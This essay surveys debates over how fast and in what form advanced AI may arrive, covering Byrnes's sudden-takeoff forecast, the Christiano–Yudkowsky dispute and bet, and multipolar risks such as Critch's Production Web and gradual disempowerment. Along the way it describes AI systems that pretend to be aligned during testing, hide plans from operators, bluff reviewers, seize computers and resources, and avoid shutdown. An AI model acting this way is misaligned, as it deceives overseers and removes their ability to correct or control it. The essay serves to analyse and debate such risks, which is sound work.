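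Byrnes's figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the last stretch, from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He thinks most of the work comes before that, while language models can still do better at anything the new method can do. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way past what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as the program AlphaZero did with board games. He argues that any obstacle that could keep such a system from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing impressive work. Once it reached human level, its makers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

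His estimates of the computing power needed are just as far from common opinion. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation that language models took in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He does not defend these figures in *Foom & Doom 1*, and says they come largely from his opinions about what the brain computes.

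Byrnes estimates that the new method will take at most two years, and possibly no time at all, to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. In the zero case, a single training run reaches both points, perhaps within the same week. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the period further, but he thinks it would make little difference, since an AI that is already excellent at AI research would be excellent at everything else too. He also expects almost no commercial use beforehand, because cheap training creates little pressure for revenue, and an engineer who could prepare the current version for customers would do better to improve it. He thinks the new method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

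A further argument is needed to explain why there would be only one winner. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known, which seems to make a large lead unlikely. But he argues that the first much stronger AI would still find plenty of "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as profitable trades or poorly secured computers, even if weaker AIs had been spreading for years. A world that offers no more of these opportunities to a person of average ability may offer many to a superintelligence. The first AI to seize some chips could then use them to seize more.

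Byrnes gives the same reply to the hope, in Carlsmith's essay on first critical tries, that we can avoid ever having a single AI able to take over. He agrees that such an AI would be terrible but sees no way to avoid it. His argument holds only if each step in ability is large compared with the time rivals have to catch up. Someone who expects many small steps can accept everything he writes about free energy and still expect several powerful AIs.

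### Would someone have found it already?

An obvious objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that people have spent a long time and a great deal of money looking for better AI methods, so they would probably have found a vastly better one by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that carries a million-dollar prize and may still turn out to have a short proof. These examples show that simple ideas can stay hidden, but to argue that one remains hidden in AI, Byrnes relies on the brain.

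Greenblatt made a stronger version of the objection in a comment on Byrnes's post. He argued that before anyone has the complete method, they will have a worse version that needs far more computing power, so it will first work on a large cluster of machines. He expects someone to use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers would also combine the early version with language models, and progress would join the existing trend more smoothly.

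Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means. Byrnes thinks a module in her head that made her repeat Bob's words instead would get in the way of her learning. He compared language models to the older Go programs, which played quite well, and the new method to AlphaGo, which overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports Greenblatt's own side. It implies that language models will do a large share of human work before a new method beats the best people, and that the new method will take a year or two and vast computing resources to do so, far more than a box in a basement could supply.

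Another commenter argued that because evolution builds things through small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's method might consist of some twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. A few of them could give a slow or expensive human-level AI, and finding the rest could take years. A third commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes similarly argued that the partial versions might exist but wouldn't impress anybody.

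Greenblatt also argued that a simple core doesn't mean quick progress. He thought a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took years of research. Byrnes asked what that research had consisted of, and later wrote his own answer.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) addresses how much a new method can still improve once people are working on it. On one view, researchers soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. On the other, thousands of person-years of small improvements remain, which together make the method many times more efficient. If the second view were right, Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years would be absurdly low.

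Common estimates seem to favour the second view. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of about 4,000 over eight years. But Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018 come to less than a factor of ten, excluding the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their small experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that untested innovations would add less than another factor of ten.

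Byrnes attributes much of the gap to scale. The Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with model size. If it was twice as efficient at 2018 model sizes and twenty times as efficient at 2025 sizes, Epoch's method would show a tenfold algorithmic improvement between those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

He checked his account against nanochat, a small program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on one set of tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better engineering for 2.5 and better training text for 8. He expects a brain-like method to depend much less on training text and to need little computation, so experiments would be quick. He therefore thinks the history of language models supports a sudden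 takeoff after a change of method.

Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, wrote the post quickly, and considers the comparison weak evidence either way. One of his estimates also partly supports Greenblatt. He thinks engineering alone might make a hasty first implementation 20 times more efficient. If so, the first version would need a larger machine than the final one, as Greenblatt expects, though the gap might close within months. On this evidence, a rapid takeoff looks easier to defend than one achieved by a small project with little hardware.

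One commenter also asked why, if language models stall, anyone should expect a better method within ten years, when neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for so long. Greenblatt replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the search. A training run with roughly the computation of a human lifetime cost about $200,000 when he wrote, and he expected it to cost about $30,000 five years later. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at around 20% even if current progress stalls. His forecast doesn't address the speed of takeoff, but 20% is too large to ignore, and the estimate comes from one of Byrnes's critics.

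### The argument from the first critical try

The claim about method can hold even if the forecast is wrong. Its best-known form is that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the first critical try. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) thought people could manage alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He illustrated the difficulty of succeeding without them with the history of neural networks. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated function that transmits the training signal badly through many layers. A much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far better, but the field took decades to discover it and adopt it widely. Yudkowsky expects alignment to have similarly simple and robust solutions, but he expects people to make their first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids.

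Practice on weaker systems may not reveal a coming treacherous turn. MIRI compares such practice to testing whether people would abuse high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching, since friendly and unfriendly candidates would play alike.

How much a clean test record tells you depends on how well the AI can hide. Suppose you think there is an even chance that an AI is only pretending to be friendly. If a pretender never slips, the odds are still even after a thousand clean tests. If it slips in one test out of a hundred, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a mistake, so a clean record over those tests cuts the probability of pretence from 50% to under 5%.

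Critics argue that early AIs that pretend to be aligned will slip up. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try but says they can learn about it beforehand from experiments and failures. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which collects such objections, quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who thought Yudkowsky's phrase "first critical try" played down the value of trial and error on tries that aren't critical. Carlsmith cites the moon landing to show that people sometimes get a complex technical project right the first time by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the core of the worry is that AI may not allow such practice.

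MIRI expects the first AIs that try deception to be bad at it, but argues that catching them may not be enough. Some observers will conclude that the behaviour is harmless, and developers who train away any sign of it may teach the AI to conceal it better. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which a model trained with secret instructions hid them during evaluation and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the result shows that a model can hide a goal, but not how often one would form such a goal unprompted. The model's incompetent reasoning is also the kind of early slip that critics hope to catch.

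Byrnes has a different answer, which applies only to his own forecast. If the new kind of AI goes from obscurity to superintelligence in under two years and nobody deploys it on the way, there will be few small failures to study. Testing would also be less reliable, because the brain-like systems he expects keep learning. A system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out the following week.

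Having only one try at aligning a superintelligence is a reason to do theoretical work in advance, but also a reason to delay building one. MIRI, whose 2014 agenda set out the theory problems, concluded in 2025 that governments should halt progress towards superintelligence. It thought that solving alignment could take several generations of researchers, and doubted that researchers in even a well-funded crash programme would recognise a correct solution.

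### Work that has to come first

Byrnes argues that, given the lack of warning, alignment research and safe ways to test the new systems would have to be ready while the method still looked like a curiosity. He doesn't think researchers could leave the work to the new AIs, because a misaligned assistant would at best want to impress its users, and people have often found wrong ideas about alignment impressive. He also expects that by the time these AIs could help, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for them than solving alignment. He doesn't expect regulation to gain much time when tens of thousands of groups could train the system. He also thinks the problem is neglected. When he opened the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, he scrolled past 20 posts before he found one that didn't concern today's language models or assume that they lead to superintelligence.

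*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) makes an argument that doesn't depend on a forecast of takeoff speed. In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for AI, humanity probably survives anyway. So the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly worlds in which this process fails, and people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

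Most of the expected benefit of alignment theory can come from an unlikely scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden takeoff has a 10% chance. A year of theory now raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point if takeoff is sudden, but by only 0.05 points if it is gradual, because people could do the same work later with real systems to study. The sudden case then contributes 0.1 points to the expected benefit and the gradual case 0.045, so the sudden case provides more than two thirds of the total.

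But the result depends on whether the theory describes the AI that people eventually build. If only a quarter of the work applies to the real system in the sudden case, that case's contribution drops to 0.025 and the gradual case matters more. Wentworth's argument covers where the danger lies but not how much anyone can reduce it. Researchers without feedback usually make slower progress, and a case they choose for its difficulty can differ from the real one in ways they can't detect.

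Defenders have two answers to this. Byrnes bets on one design, AI that resembles the brain. Researchers can study brains now, as he does, which gives his work something to check against. But Greenblatt thinks brain-like AI is less likely than not, even if the eventual method is very different from language models. MIRI instead makes a claim about any AI that can carry out long and difficult projects, whatever its makers built it from. It argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish has nothing like human desires, yet it adapts to every obstacle and keeps playing to win. On this view, an AI capable of long projects would act similarly, and almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

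MIRI's answer supports a general theory of goal-directed systems better than it supports theorems about a perfect maximiser, because a real system could pursue goals persistently and still have inconsistent preferences. Even a correct theory of the hardest case would help in milder cases only if the transfer claim holds.

Wentworth's argument also applies beyond the single-AI scenario. People can fail to correct a mistake because the AI improved too quickly, because they couldn't see the problem, or because they saw it but had come to depend on the system. The last two can happen over decades and with many AIs. His reasoning gives researchers grounds to study failures that people can't fix by trial and error. They would also need to accept the forecast of a fast, single-AI takeoff to assume that one AI will cause those failures.

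## The case for gradual progress in systems like today's

Christiano offers the best-known alternative to the single-AI forecast. He too expects AI to become far more capable than people, but he thinks weaker AI will probably transform the economy for years before superintelligence arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

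### Weaker AI comes first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that the world should be changing quickly by the time the strongest AI appears. He reasoned that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they can build the best one, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Three years later Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, then argued with Christiano on a chat server. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), quotes much of the essay.

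Investors' incentives are one reason to expect gradual progress. If someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train a less powerful AI that would still transform the world, and earning enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and the takeoff would have started with that earlier system.

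To make this testable, he forecast that world output would complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He added that an eight-year doubling would come before the first two-year doubling, which means a period of about 9% annual growth before one of about 41%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked whether past accelerations fit the pattern and found a possible exception around 9000 BC, when agriculture began. He thought it unlikely that the slower doubling, over 24,000 years, had happened first, though the records are sparse.

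Christiano meant that AI would have a larger effect on the world, and sooner, than in a fast takeoff, although the common name for this view, "slow takeoff", suggests that AI will matter later. Suppose that superintelligence is 20 years away at today's rate of research. If AI gives researchers no help until the end, superintelligence arrives in year 20. Suppose instead that AI doubles the pace of research after eight years and doubles it again three years later. Researchers do eight years' worth of work in the first period and six years' worth in the second, then finish the remaining six years' worth in a year and a half. Superintelligence arrives after 12.5 years, and AI has been changing the world since year eight.

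Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence will become reachable. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also think superintelligence is harder to reach, so in 2021 they tended to expect large effects later than he did. In a slow takeoff, large effects come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but not necessarily at an earlier date.

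### Guns, aeroplanes and bombs

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on this dispute, argues that most technologies improve smoothly because they combine many small inventions and usually work fairly well without some of them. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and the arquebus, musket and rifle were successive improvements. The essay describes two kinds of exception. Aeroplanes arrived suddenly mainly because so few people were working on flight that one small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until every part is in place, however much money a government spends.

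Christiano expects people to see advanced AI coming and to invest heavily, which would rule out the first kind of exception. Yudkowsky replied that total investment is the wrong thing to measure. The world was spending plenty on travel when the Wright brothers built their aircraft, and plenty on software when a small team at the AI company DeepMind built its Go program. He argued that inventors often succeed in areas close to the ones getting the money, so someone could spend a billion dollars on the path to superintelligence before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

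Yudkowsky's main evidence for the second kind of exception is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI companies select for usefulness directly and would find such changes early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, only because its managers had overlooked something obvious.

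Yudkowsky accepted that AI developers select for different things than evolution did. He thought the example still showed that a small change to a brain can produce abilities that spread across every field at once, and that AI researchers could stumble on a similar change. Christiano's explanation weakens the analogy as a forecast of how AI will develop, but it doesn't rule out such a change.

They also disagreed about whether self-improvement has a threshold. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reaction, in which a small change in the multiplication factor, the average number of new reactions that each reaction sets off, can lead to a very different outcome. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold at a factor of 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001.

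Christiano argued that if human researchers need a year to double the quality of AI systems, AI will take over that work when it also needs about a year. He saw no reason to expect this to happen only once AI could do the job in ten seconds. After that the doublings might take six months, then three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years, including the first. A gradual takeoff in his sense can therefore still be very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point by comparison with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the article describes, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

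### Prosaic alignment

Christiano's forecast about the speed of AI progress also gives a reason to care about how AI systems are designed. If AI advances through a long series of useful products, the last one before superintelligence will probably resemble the one before it, and the series leads back to systems researchers can study now. Christiano therefore proposed working on what he called prosaic alignment, which assumes people will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning.

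Knowing the method changes the mathematics. In place of an agent with a utility function, the theorist starts from a training process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, θ, to raise its average score:

J(θ) = Σ P(x) × R(x, m(x)).

Here x is a task, P(x) is how often it comes up in training, m(x) is the response of the model with settings θ, and R is the rating that a person or program gives that response. The formula looks like expected utility, but R is a measurement that people apply from outside, whereas U was the agent's own goal. The formula doesn't imply that the trained model wants a high R or anything else in particular.

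The gap between ratings and what people want raises the question of how people can rate the work of a system that knows more than they do. Suppose reviewers give 1 for a program that looks correct and 0 for anything else. A model that writes correct programs 80% of the time and admits failure otherwise scores 0.8. An equally skilled model that bluffs whenever it fails scores 0.9 if reviewers miss half of the bluffs, so training favours the bluffer. Catching more bluffs narrows the difference but never reverses it, because a caught bluff scores 0, the same as an admitted failure. If reviewers instead subtract a point for each bluff they catch, and they catch nine in ten, the bluffer's score drops to 0.64. Much of the work on oversight tries to raise that detection rate. Christiano's proposals include splitting a hard question into parts that a person with AI assistants can check, and having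 two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge.

Even a perfect rating would not determine which model training produces. Two models can give identical answers on every training task, and so have the same J, when one has the intended goal and the other gives good answers because they will get it released. Which one training tends to find depends on how it searches through possible settings, and theorists can study that without knowing who else is building AI. This is the treacherous turn again, but theorists can now examine a particular training process for its causes.

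Even a model with no hidden plan may not report the information it has. A model might read a company's accounts and detect a fraud too subtle for any auditor. If its trainers had rewarded it for agreeing with auditors, the highest-scoring answer would be that the accounts are clean. Christiano and colleagues later formalized this difficulty as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

None of these questions requires a fast takeoff or a leader far ahead of its rivals, though they usually still concern one model and its trainers.

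### Failures without a sudden jump

Researchers who expect gradual progress need their own account of how things go wrong, since people would have years to notice problems and fix them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells two stories of how this could happen.

In the first, training works well for goals that people can measure and badly for the rest. A police force can more easily train a system to reduce reported crimes, which it has data on, than to reduce crime itself. A company can more easily train a system to make customers say they are satisfied than to improve their lives. At first, improving the measure also serves the real goal, and everyone benefits. As the systems get better, they find ways to improve the measure without serving the goal, including ways to mislead the people who check. Those people can add new measures, but the systems learn to satisfy these too.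 Human judgment gradually loses its influence over what happens, without any single system rebelling or any clear moment when people lose control. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who summed up the result as "you kind of get what you can measure".

The second story is the cascade of influence-seeking systems. Christiano's explanation of how such systems arise relies on the selection problem above. A system that wants influence has a reason to perform well in training, because developers keep and deploy systems that perform well. Testing for bad behaviour will remove the clumsy influence-seekers but may miss the careful ones.

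These systems fail together because their good behaviour depends on the same conditions. Each one cooperates while society works normally, since a system that misbehaves alone gets shut down. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes shutdown less likely for all of them at once. When some systems stop cooperating, the disorder gives the others a reason to stop as well.

The first story is slow enough that people might correct it partway through. Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed agnostic about whether such gradual harms counted as existential risks.

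MacAskill thought that the newer arguments had little in common with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's except their conclusion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* disagrees. It reads the older argument as showing that AI at or above human level in every respect would be enough for explosive growth, which Christiano accepts. In an interview quoted in the essay, he said that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would already be very fast by the time human-level AI existed. They disagree about how much the world changes before then.

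### The search for a bet

In the 2021 exchange, Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for something they could bet on. He thought people who claim that events proved them right should have said beforehand what they expected. Over several conversations, they found a few differences in their predictions.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Steady improvement from a nearly useless start | Could stagnate for five years or leap ahead in two |
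| Investment in AI | Trillions of dollars before superintelligence | Unlikely, because regulation blocks most profitable uses |
| World output | Very likely more than 10% growth in some year before a catastrophe | On trend until a sudden end, though 10% is possible |
| AI gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8% | At least 16% |

Most of their predictions were hard to bet on. Yudkowsky's distinctive prediction was about the last few months before a catastrophe, and he thought a wide range of earlier events would be compatible with it. Christiano's was about growth that might come decades later. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but he admitted that Yudkowsky could win only when the end of the world looked close. They also couldn't agree on how to measure AI progress. Christiano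 suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky said this would be interesting to know but saw no clear connection to anything important.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did settle on a bet about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students solve six problems over two days, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a 16% probability and Christiano 8%. For anyone who trusted both equally at the start and took these probabilities at face value, a gold medal would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, while a failure would raise Christiano's relative credibility by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might move his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

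In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked under the contestants' time limits without tools or internet access. A later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that the prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

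Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is weak evidence about who is right on takeoff. Christiano had warned beforehand that few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, so a surprise there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth where competition is intense. He had also worried that, with four attempts, an AI might get an easy year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that this was roughly what happened. The 2025 contest had only one hard problem, which the AI systems failed to solve. Only one other contest since 2000 had just one hard problem. Epoch AI considered solving the other five problems in 2025 an incremental step, mostly in reliability. Christiano had said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems.

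The less formal predictions have had mixed results. Christiano guessed that OpenAI's coding model Codex would quickly reach annual revenue of less than $10 million and then double it every year, which gives at most about $160 million after four years. In November 2025 Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, reported annualised revenue above a billion dollars. Programmers adopted these tools through a series of improving products, as he expected, but much faster than his figures implied. Investment has grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

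Christiano also expected competitors to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, and predicted that the company would lose ground to other firms exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. This miss matters for his wider argument because he had said that it is hard for one company to pull ahead once an industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky made no counterprediction about Nvidia, so the miss does little to support his view. World output has not come close to doubling over a four-year period, and neither of them expected it to by now.

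### Critics who expect a sudden end, and critics who expect slower change

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a gradual takeoff wouldn't save anyone. He granted that a company might sell a superhuman translator for six months before the catastrophe, and commented, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would not act on them, because it would expect to get caught. One that could hide all of them might act at once, so its behaviour could change overnight even though its abilities had grown smoothly. On this view there is still a first critical try, and the years before it are less useful as practice than they seem.

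He also doubted that people would use a warning well. Operators who saw an early system avoid actions they disliked would probably congratulate themselves on its good behaviour. If one project got scared and stopped, another would continue. He compared this to Covid, a plainly visible and fairly predictable emergency in which rich countries still stopped building vaccine factories once they had their own doses. Christiano's forecast that the world will already be alarmed doesn't resolve this objection, since alarmed governments can still choose bad policies.

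Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change than Christiano does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and adoption by people and institutions, and they argue that adoption determines how quickly the effects arrive. Factory owners took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

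Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject Christiano's second premise, that an AI only slightly worse than the best would soon have almost as much effect. They also think normal commercial caution offers protection, because an organisation would not hand important decisions to a system that had failed at minor ones. They regard deception during testing as a tractable engineering problem. They expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI, and they prefer policies that help society absorb accidents and misuse to those built around preventing superintelligence.

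Yudkowsky rejects the same premise for nearly the same reason. He thinks regulators and institutions will keep capable AI out of most of the economy, so AI will have almost no visible effect on world output before the end. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a post about AI's economic effects, distinguishes a slow takeoff with economic consequences from one without them. In the second case, AI abilities could rise steadily for years while economic growth stayed ordinary, and Christiano's test would give no indication of how capable the systems had become.

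Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about where an AI's power comes from. If it comes from the roles people give AI, slow adoption limits the harm AI can do. If an AI can gain power by acting without permission, slow adoption mainly removes the economic warning signs.

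## The case for many systems with many owners

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how fast AI will improve, but both mostly ask what a powerful AI will want and how its makers could control it. Other researchers expect many powerful systems with many owners. They think people could lose control of the world because of how those systems interact, even if no single system tries to take over.

This multipolar position contains several claims, and a person can accept one without the others. One is that competition could destroy humanity with no single actor responsible, and another is that people will lose influence once institutions no longer need them. Some researchers also forecast that general ability will first appear in a network of specialised agents. Others criticise the standard mathematics of machine learning for modelling one decision-maker and treating everyone else as part of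 its environment.

### From one person and one AI to many of each

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) observed that most technical research on catastrophic risk from AI had studied one person, or one unified institution, delegating a task to one AI system, which they call single/single delegation. Their notation counts human parties and AI systems separately, with the human parties first. A company that runs a thousand different AI systems is single/multi, three countries that share one system are multi/single, and an economy of rival companies with their own systems is multi/multi.

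Critch and Krueger doubt that single/single delegation would last. Their multiplicity thesis is that soon after someone learns to use a powerful AI effectively, other people will have reasons to share or copy it. Outsiders will want some control over anything so influential. Its creators may disagree about what to do with it, especially if they never expected to succeed. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own.

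A dangerous system might have more than one maker. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a powerful AI that manages machine-learning projects but lacks some key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm, which the first group's system finds and uses to gain that ability. Nobody can then stop the system from transforming the world, although neither group built such a system on its own or checked whether people could survive it.

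People might be able to work out how to live with many powerful systems once they had them. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol in favour of this view, because governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer. They cite two examples against it. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and mustard gas before their leaders had worked out how such weapons changed war. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the American stock market fell suddenly because of the interaction of rival trading programs. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow, but they recommend studying the multi/multi case in technical detail before anyone needs the answers.

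### The Production Web

A year later, Critch (2021) illustrated this concern with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins with researchers publishing a new algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies use it to sell management software that reads a firm's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all firms end up automating.

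The most automated firms work fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Those in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing together form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms. One of them adapts its management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the human staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

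Each firm's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry, though its real objective is a large, opaque set of numbers that its makers tuned during the boom. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the firms because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The firms settle their accounts in digital currencies that auditors can't easily follow. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms then use up resources that people need and machines don't.

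Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on how the firms spend their money. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance.

Critch calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when something disturbs one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which participant carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even though different people lead at different times.

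This robustness usually comes from a control loop, which corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. A firm that automates slowly loses customers to one that automates quickly, so it either speeds up or disappears. Shutting down one firm, or fixing its AI, leaves a gap that another firm fills. Critch thinks changing one company's behaviour might even be harder than changing the structure around it, just as persuading one friend to leave can be harder than persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else.

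The same catastrophe then has two correct descriptions, which suggest different remedies. One is that many agents each contributed a little, which suggests giving every one of them a strong preference for human survival. The other is that competition took control away from people and then drove them extinct, which suggests reducing the pressure and creating more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary, though Christiano replied that companies whose AIs truly served their shareholders would not let those shareholders die.

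Wars can have the same structure. Critch imagines two countries that each use AI to watch the other's weapons and retaliate automatically with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, human officers are in charge, with public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, and a false report leads to the same outcome. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the disaster also depends on the policy of deterring threats with threats.

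Not every such process is harmful. Critch supports a proposal that would use market pressure to protect people by letting private regulators compete to find good ways of managing AI risk.

Two reviewers on the forum where the essay appeared disagreed about its value. One had asked every researcher he mentored to read it, because it shows that AI could cause a catastrophe without any agent taking over. The other thought that the biggest problems come from agents and that the essay distracts from them. Even the admirer doubted that firms would always adopt the most efficient method, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object. Factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity, which supports this doubt. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice the process, but it would not weaken the competition that keeps it going.

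### Institutions that stop needing people

Critch's story ends in extinction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future through ordinary trends and incentives, without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI that is hostile to them. They argue that the economy, culture and the state have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without people. They expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship, and each institution to have less reason to serve people as it comes to rely on machines.

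Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choices, from the influence people have because they are needed. Suppose a government gets nine-tenths of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would ruin it within months, so it has to keep workers reasonably content, whatever the constitution requires. Now suppose automated companies pay nine-tenths of the tax and people live on state benefits. Citizens can still vote, but if the government ignores the result, a strike would cost it very little revenue. People have lost most of their bargaining power, even though nobody has repealed a right or attacked anyone.

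This scenario doesn't require a fast takeoff, a decisive strategic advantage or a single AI, and every AI in it could be doing what its owner asked. As in the single-AI scenario, failure could be permanent, because people who have lost their influence may have no way to win it back. As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues propose better data on how much influence people still have, international coordination, regulation, and research into how societies stay responsive to their members.

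*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A society that was losing control might slow the technology down, so proponents of these accounts have to explain why it wouldn't. Competition between companies and countries is a possible explanation, which makes Critch's control loop important to the case.

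The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks other disasters could come earlier and faster than gradual disempowerment, particularly if people fail to align a superintelligence on the first try. He still regards disempowerment as a major problem in worlds that avoid those disasters, and knows of no good solution. On his view, it would remain to be solved even if work on the single-AI scenario succeeded.

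### General ability in a patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, questions the expectation that artificial general intelligence will arrive as one system. Under its "patchwork AGI hypothesis", a network of individually limited agents could become able to do everything people routinely do by passing each piece of work to the agent that does it best.

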